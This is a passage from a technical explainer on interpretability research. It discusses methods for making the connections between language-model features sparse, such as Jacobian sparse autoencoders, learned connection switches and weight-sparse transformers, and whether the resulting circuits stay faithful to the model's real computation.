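An MLP isn't linear, so they first checked how much accuracy a linear map loses. They fitted both a linear map and a small MLP to the same features, without the sparsity term. They called a later feature linear if the linear map's error, after scaling for the layer, was less than 0.001 above the small MLP's. 78% of features were linear in layer 1, 96% in layer 2, 97% in layer 3, 98% in layer 4 and 99.1% in layer 5.

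The researchers describe the 0.001 threshold as somewhat arbitrary, and rare features can pass it too easily. Suppose a feature is active on one token in 10,000 and the linear map misses it completely, with a squared error of 5 on that token. The error averaged over all tokens is only 0.0005, so the feature counts as linear.

With the sparsity term added, some features had very short lists of inputs. One in layer 1 was

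later feature = 0.26 × "former" + 0.23 × "old" + 0.10 × "young"

This works like a weighted "or", so the later feature is active on all three words, but only about half as strongly on "young". Another feature was 0.68 × "said" − 0.21 × "said after a quotation", which the researchers interpret as "said" with no quotation before it. The weights alone only partly suppress the feature after a quotation. If both inputs have an activation of 10, the second lowers the sum from 6.8 to 4.7, and the sum reaches zero only if the second input is more than three times as active as the first.

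We can't tell from these examples how many inputs a typical feature has. The researchers report that a typical later feature in layer 4 had 9 weights above 0.1, while the least linear one had 112. But those weights come from the hidden units of the small MLP they fitted, not from the earlier features. Each hidden unit can combine many earlier features, so nine weights could represent nine inputs or several hundred.

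Regression can also choose the wrong inputs. Suppose the real MLP computes 0.5a + 0.5b, and features a and b nearly always have the same activation. The map 1.0 × a predicts the result just as well with one input instead of two. It fails only on the rare text where a is active without b.

The researchers may have seen this when they tried the same regression on attention layers. Features on the current token alone predicted many of the features after attention, although attention can bring in information from every earlier token. With 20 active features per token, attention at the 200th token can use 4,000 features, while the regression had only the current token's 20. The heads may have attended mostly to the current token. Or those 20 features may have been correlated with what the heads brought from earlier tokens, in which case the regression listed inputs that the model didn't use.

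### Penalising the Jacobian

*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, the paper that measured derivatives across an MLP, also penalises them while the features are still in training. It trains the input and output SAEs together. If J_ij is the derivative of output feature i with respect to input feature j, the table of all these derivatives is the Jacobian, and the loss is

loss = input SAE's error + output SAE's error + (λ / k²) × (sum of all |J_ij|)

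Here k is the number of features that each SAE keeps active per token, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With 32,000 features in each SAE, the full Jacobian would have about a billion entries per token. But only entries between active features can be non-zero, so with k = 32 there are at most 32 × 32 = 1,024 of them, which makes training practical. On Pythia-70M, a pair of Jacobian SAEs took 72 minutes to train, compared with 33 minutes for one ordinary SAE.

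An output feature can therefore have at most 32 inputs on one token, even without the penalty. The derivatives between active features are almost never exactly zero, so the researchers measure the share of them above small thresholds such as 0.01. For example, if 10% of the 1,024 derivatives were above the threshold, there would be about 102 connections, or roughly three per output feature.

Jacobian SAEs had far fewer large Jacobian entries than ordinary SAEs. The best balance between sparsity and reconstruction came at a λ of about 0.5 for Pythia-410M and about 1 for Pythia-70M. At these values, replacing the model's activations with their reconstructions harmed its predictions only slightly more than with ordinary SAEs. At higher values, reconstruction got worse, almost entirely in the output SAE. Both kinds of SAE scored similarly on an automatic test of how well a language model could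 explain their features.

Training can reduce a penalty on the total size of the derivatives by shrinking all of them, so a lower penalty doesn't always mean that a feature depends on fewer inputs. If a feature has derivatives of 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1, halving them all reduces the total from 8 to 4. Keeping the 4 and removing the rest gives the same total, but leaves only one input. The researchers also compared measures that depend mostly on the largest derivatives. They found that the Jacobian had become slightly smaller overall, but most of the change was a real increase in sparsity.

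Derivatives describe only small changes, but these also predicted larger ones well. The researchers lowered an input feature's activation by 1, when a typical activation was 2.5, and in 97.7% of cases the output feature changed by nearly the amount the derivative predicted. In a sample from Pythia-70M, 88% of the relationships between single input and output features were linear, and another 10% were linear above a threshold.

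A large derivative still doesn't mean a large contribution, as two pairs of features from the paper show. The first pair is active just before "'t" in words like "didn't". In its top example, the derivative is 0.40 and the input feature's activation reaches 19.4, so the input could supply up to about 7.7, more than the output feature's highest activation of 6.2. The second pair has examples containing the word "there". Its derivative is similar, at 0.33, but in one example the input's activation never exceeds 0.57, so it can supply at most 0.19, while the output feature reaches 4.7. Both pairs would count as strong connections in the Jacobian, but the second pair's input would be minor in an attribution graph.

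The method also covers only one MLP at a time. It can reduce the number of same-token inputs that an MLP combines, but it does not reduce inputs from other tokens or from the many earlier layers that write to the residual stream.

### Learning which virtual weights to keep

Another experiment on Pythia-70M applied sparsity to connections throughout the model. It combined a CLT with SAEs on the outputs of the attention layers, and gave every virtual weight between two features a switch. Leaving out attention and bias terms, a feature's pre-activation became

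h_t = sum over earlier features s of M(s→t) × V(s→t) × a_s

where V is the virtual weight and M is either 0 or 1. Training learned which switches to turn on, and the setting was the same for every prompt. If a connection was off, its contribution was exactly zero, so there was no need to choose a cutoff afterwards.

Each training step ran the dictionaries twice. In the ordinary pass, every dictionary read the language model's real activations. In the sparse pass, each feature received only the contributions that its switches allowed, and later features were calculated from these results. The sparse pass borrowed attention patterns and normalisation from the original model but had no error nodes to correct its mistakes. The loss had four terms:

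- the reconstruction error of the ordinary pass, which gave later layers a usable training signal even when earlier layers were still inaccurate;
- the reconstruction error of the sparse pass;
- a faithfulness term that tied the sparse pass to the ordinary one;
- a penalty on the number of connections switched on.

Unlike pruning a finished dictionary, this method trains the virtual weights and the switches together. If switching off the 500 weak inputs in the earlier example lowers a feature's total from 10 to 5, training can double the strong weights to restore the total. The strong inputs would then be enough to activate the feature, but that wouldn't show that the weak inputs had been unimportant.

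The researcher varied the connection penalty and measured the median number of connections per live feature (one active at least once in about a million tokens). Reconstruction error fell as connections increased, but it stayed high and levelled off above the error of ordinary dictionaries. Some of the gap remained even with every connection on, because errors from early layers accumulated in later ones.

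The run examined most closely had a median of about 100 connections per feature. One feature, active on capitalised words after "of", had 169. Many features and connections seemed interpretable, although one inspected feature had no discernible pattern. The researcher doubted that the connections were more informative than the largest virtual weights of an ordinary dictionary, but hadn't compared them. The researcher expected clear gains only with fewer than about 20 connections per feature.

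The hundred connections are counted over all text, so far fewer can be active on one prompt. If each source were active on 5% of the tokens where the target is active, the target would have about five active inputs on a typical token. The count also excludes token embeddings, because every feature kept an unrestricted connection to the vectors that enter the first layer.

Many features were never active, which probably made reconstruction worse. Ordinary dictionaries trained the same way had a similar number of inactive features, so sparse connections weren't the main cause, although even more became inactive in the sparse pass. Feature splitting can also add hundreds of connections, for example if the dictionary has separate features for elephants, lizards and cats but none for animals in general.

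Memory is a more basic obstacle, because each possible connection needs its own switch. The 10-million-feature CLT discussed earlier has about 47 trillion pairs of features that could be connected. The researcher suggests first checking which features are active together, then using that to pick perhaps 1,000 likely sources for each feature. That would cut the number of switches to about 10 billion, but it could also exclude sources that matter only in rare texts.

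### Training the model to use less attention

The sparse version of GPT-2 that Draye and colleagues trained, which needed far fewer heads to account for an edge, also uses switches. Here, they are on connections between tokens. For a token i that attends to a token j, each head turns the connection on with probability

p_ij = σ(q_i · k_j)

where q_i and k_j are the query and key vectors and σ converts their product into a number between 0 and 1. Unlike a weak connection in ordinary attention, one that is off carries exactly nothing.

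Training minimises the expected number of connections while keeping the model's prediction loss at or below a target. The pressure towards sparsity increases when the loss is below the target and eases when it is above. The target was 3.50 for GPT-2, whose original loss was 3.48, and 2.29 for the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo, whose original loss was 2.25. After training, only 0.22% of attention connections remained active in GPT-2 and 0.44% in OLMo. Training took 7 days for GPT-2 and 14 days for OLMo on a single H100 graphics processor.

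A feature can keep more than 0.22% of its inputs from other tokens, because different heads can connect different pairs of tokens. A text of 64 tokens has 2,080 pairs in which a token can attend to itself or an earlier one. If the 0.22% figure is a share of these pairs, each head uses about 4.6 of them on average, and GPT-2's 144 heads use about 660 in total. If no two heads used the same pair, about a third of all the pairs would be directly connected, and chains of heads could link more.

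Many inputs from other tokens probably disappear, but Draye and colleagues count the heads and token pairs behind each edge, not the edges into each feature. The MLPs also remain dense, so this training does not directly reduce how many features of its own token a feature depends on.

### Setting most weights to zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, train small language models on Python code and make all of the models' weight matrices sparse. After every training step, they keep only the largest entries of each matrix and set the others to zero. The share they keep starts at 100% and gradually falls. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero. At that density, a neuron that could read from 2,000 dimensions of the residual stream would read from two on average.

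These models have sparse connections without a dictionary, so their graphs have no reconstruction errors. The nodes are neurons, attention channels (single entries of a head's query, key or value vectors), and a component's reads from and writes to individual dimensions of the residual stream. Each edge is a non-zero weight.

To find the circuit for a task, Gao and colleagues remove as many nodes as they can while keeping the model accurate on that task. They replace each removed node's activation with its average over the training text. Across 20 simple coding tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same overall prediction loss.

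They also studied three circuits by hand and counted all the edges of the main components, including edges the task didn't use. The last column is the average.

| Task | Main components | All their edges | Edges per component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close a string with the right quotation mark | 4 | 41 | 10 |
| Close a flat or nested list | 6 | 283 | 47 |
| Remember whether a variable is a set or a string | 7 | 100 | 14 |

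These numbers are closer to a count of inputs over all prompts than most published figures are, though they include outgoing as well as incoming edges. The quotation circuit uses only 9 of its 41 edges. One neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double ones. An attention head uses the first to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string. Gao and colleagues think one could work out this circuit without knowing the task in advance, but they are much less hopeful about the list circuit. The list circuit also involves 59 less important components with another 1,217 edges. The researchers chose all three tasks because the circuits looked simple, so typical components may have more connections.

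This method takes far more computation than the others. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect the method to produce models that compete with the best dense ones. Making a model wider while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improves its predictions and makes its circuits smaller, but they had not scaled past tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* defends the approach despite the computation it needs, because it guarantees that interactions are sparse and leaves no interference weights.

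Later work suggests that many of the surviving connections can be understood individually. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests single weights in sparse models trained on code and simple stories, with dense models for comparison. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in the sparse models had an explanation that passed the paper's checks, far more than in the dense models. But the same weight can still play different roles in different circuits.

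Sparse weights don't always make a model easier to interpret. In an experiment on vision models, circuits in sparse models had about 2.5 times fewer edges than those in dense models, but the share of active nodes was the same or higher. Neurons and SAE features were no more interpretable in the sparse models. Fewer edges per node can therefore mean that the computation is spread over more nodes, which leaves just as much to understand.

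### Is it still the same computation?

Each of these methods could produce short lists of inputs by describing a computation that the original model doesn't perform. A reader of the online announcement of *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* raised a version of this objection, arguing that the method makes the autoencoders' computation sparse rather than the language model's.

A sparser description isn't necessarily a different computation, though. Suppose an MLP takes two numbers, a and b, and returns x = 2a + b and y = a + 2b. Each output depends on both inputs, so there are four connections. But if we describe the same function by sums and differences, we get

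x + y = 3 × (a + b)

x − y = a − b

Now each output depends on one input, and there are two connections. The MLP has not changed, and both descriptions are equally accurate. Jacobian SAEs are trained to find a description like the second one.

The Jacobians were always sparser in the trained model than in a model with random weights, and the improvement over ordinary SAEs was also much larger in the trained model. This is good evidence that the method finds structure that the model learned, because a penalty that could make any network look sparse should work equally well on random weights.

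The loss of reconstruction quality is harder to dismiss. The output SAE could lower its penalty by leaving out the parts of the MLP's output that depend on many inputs. Those parts would end up in the reconstruction error, and the remaining features would make the MLP's computation look sparser than it is. This might also be why nearly all of the loss occurs in the output SAE, which the paper doesn't explain. Comparing Jacobian and ordinary SAEs at the same reconstruction error would help rule out this possibility.

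The switches on virtual weights also depend on a CLT, which may misrepresent the model's computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a toy model with known circuits that a CLT can replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step connections and still reproduce the behaviour. The faithfulness term in the switch experiment penalizes differences between the sparse pass and the dictionary's ordinary pass, so a low faithfulness loss wouldn't reveal steps that the ordinary pass already skips.

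The graph of a model trained to be sparse can be accurate for that model but wrong for the original. Draye and colleagues compared sparse and dense versions of GPT-2. On two tasks, 40% to 50% of the most important attention heads were the same. Of the individual token connections that a sparse head used, only 5% to 10% were among the strongest in the corresponding dense head, compared with 2% to 5% for randomly matched heads. So the sparse model makes nearly the same predictions but gets much of its information through different connections. Draye and colleagues say they never meant to preserve the original circuit. Their results show that a model can work with much sparser attention, but we can't use the sparse model's connections to count inputs in ordinary GPT-2.

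Small circuits taken from a weight-sparse model can misrepresent that model, even though the model isn't itself an approximation of another one. Gao and colleagues found that their circuits were enough for the tasks on their own, and that removing them from the full model severely harmed performance. However, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* replicates their main results and presents evidence that the circuits don't match what the models compute. This mismatch is possible because the pruning method searches for any small set of nodes that gets the answers right. With all other nodes fixed at their averages, a path that plays a small part in the full model might be enough to solve the task. Gao and colleagues say that replacing nodes with averages isn't a perfect test.

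Some evidence suggests that dense models work in similar ways. The list circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. Very long lists did cause mistakes, and dense models of similar ability made the same ones.

They also trained sparse models together with "bridges", which translate activations between a sparse model and an existing dense one. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These experiments show that the dense model represents and uses similar information, but not that it computes that information from equally few inputs. The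 sparse model gets the quotation type from two embeddings, while a dense model could combine hundreds of weak signals to get the same result.
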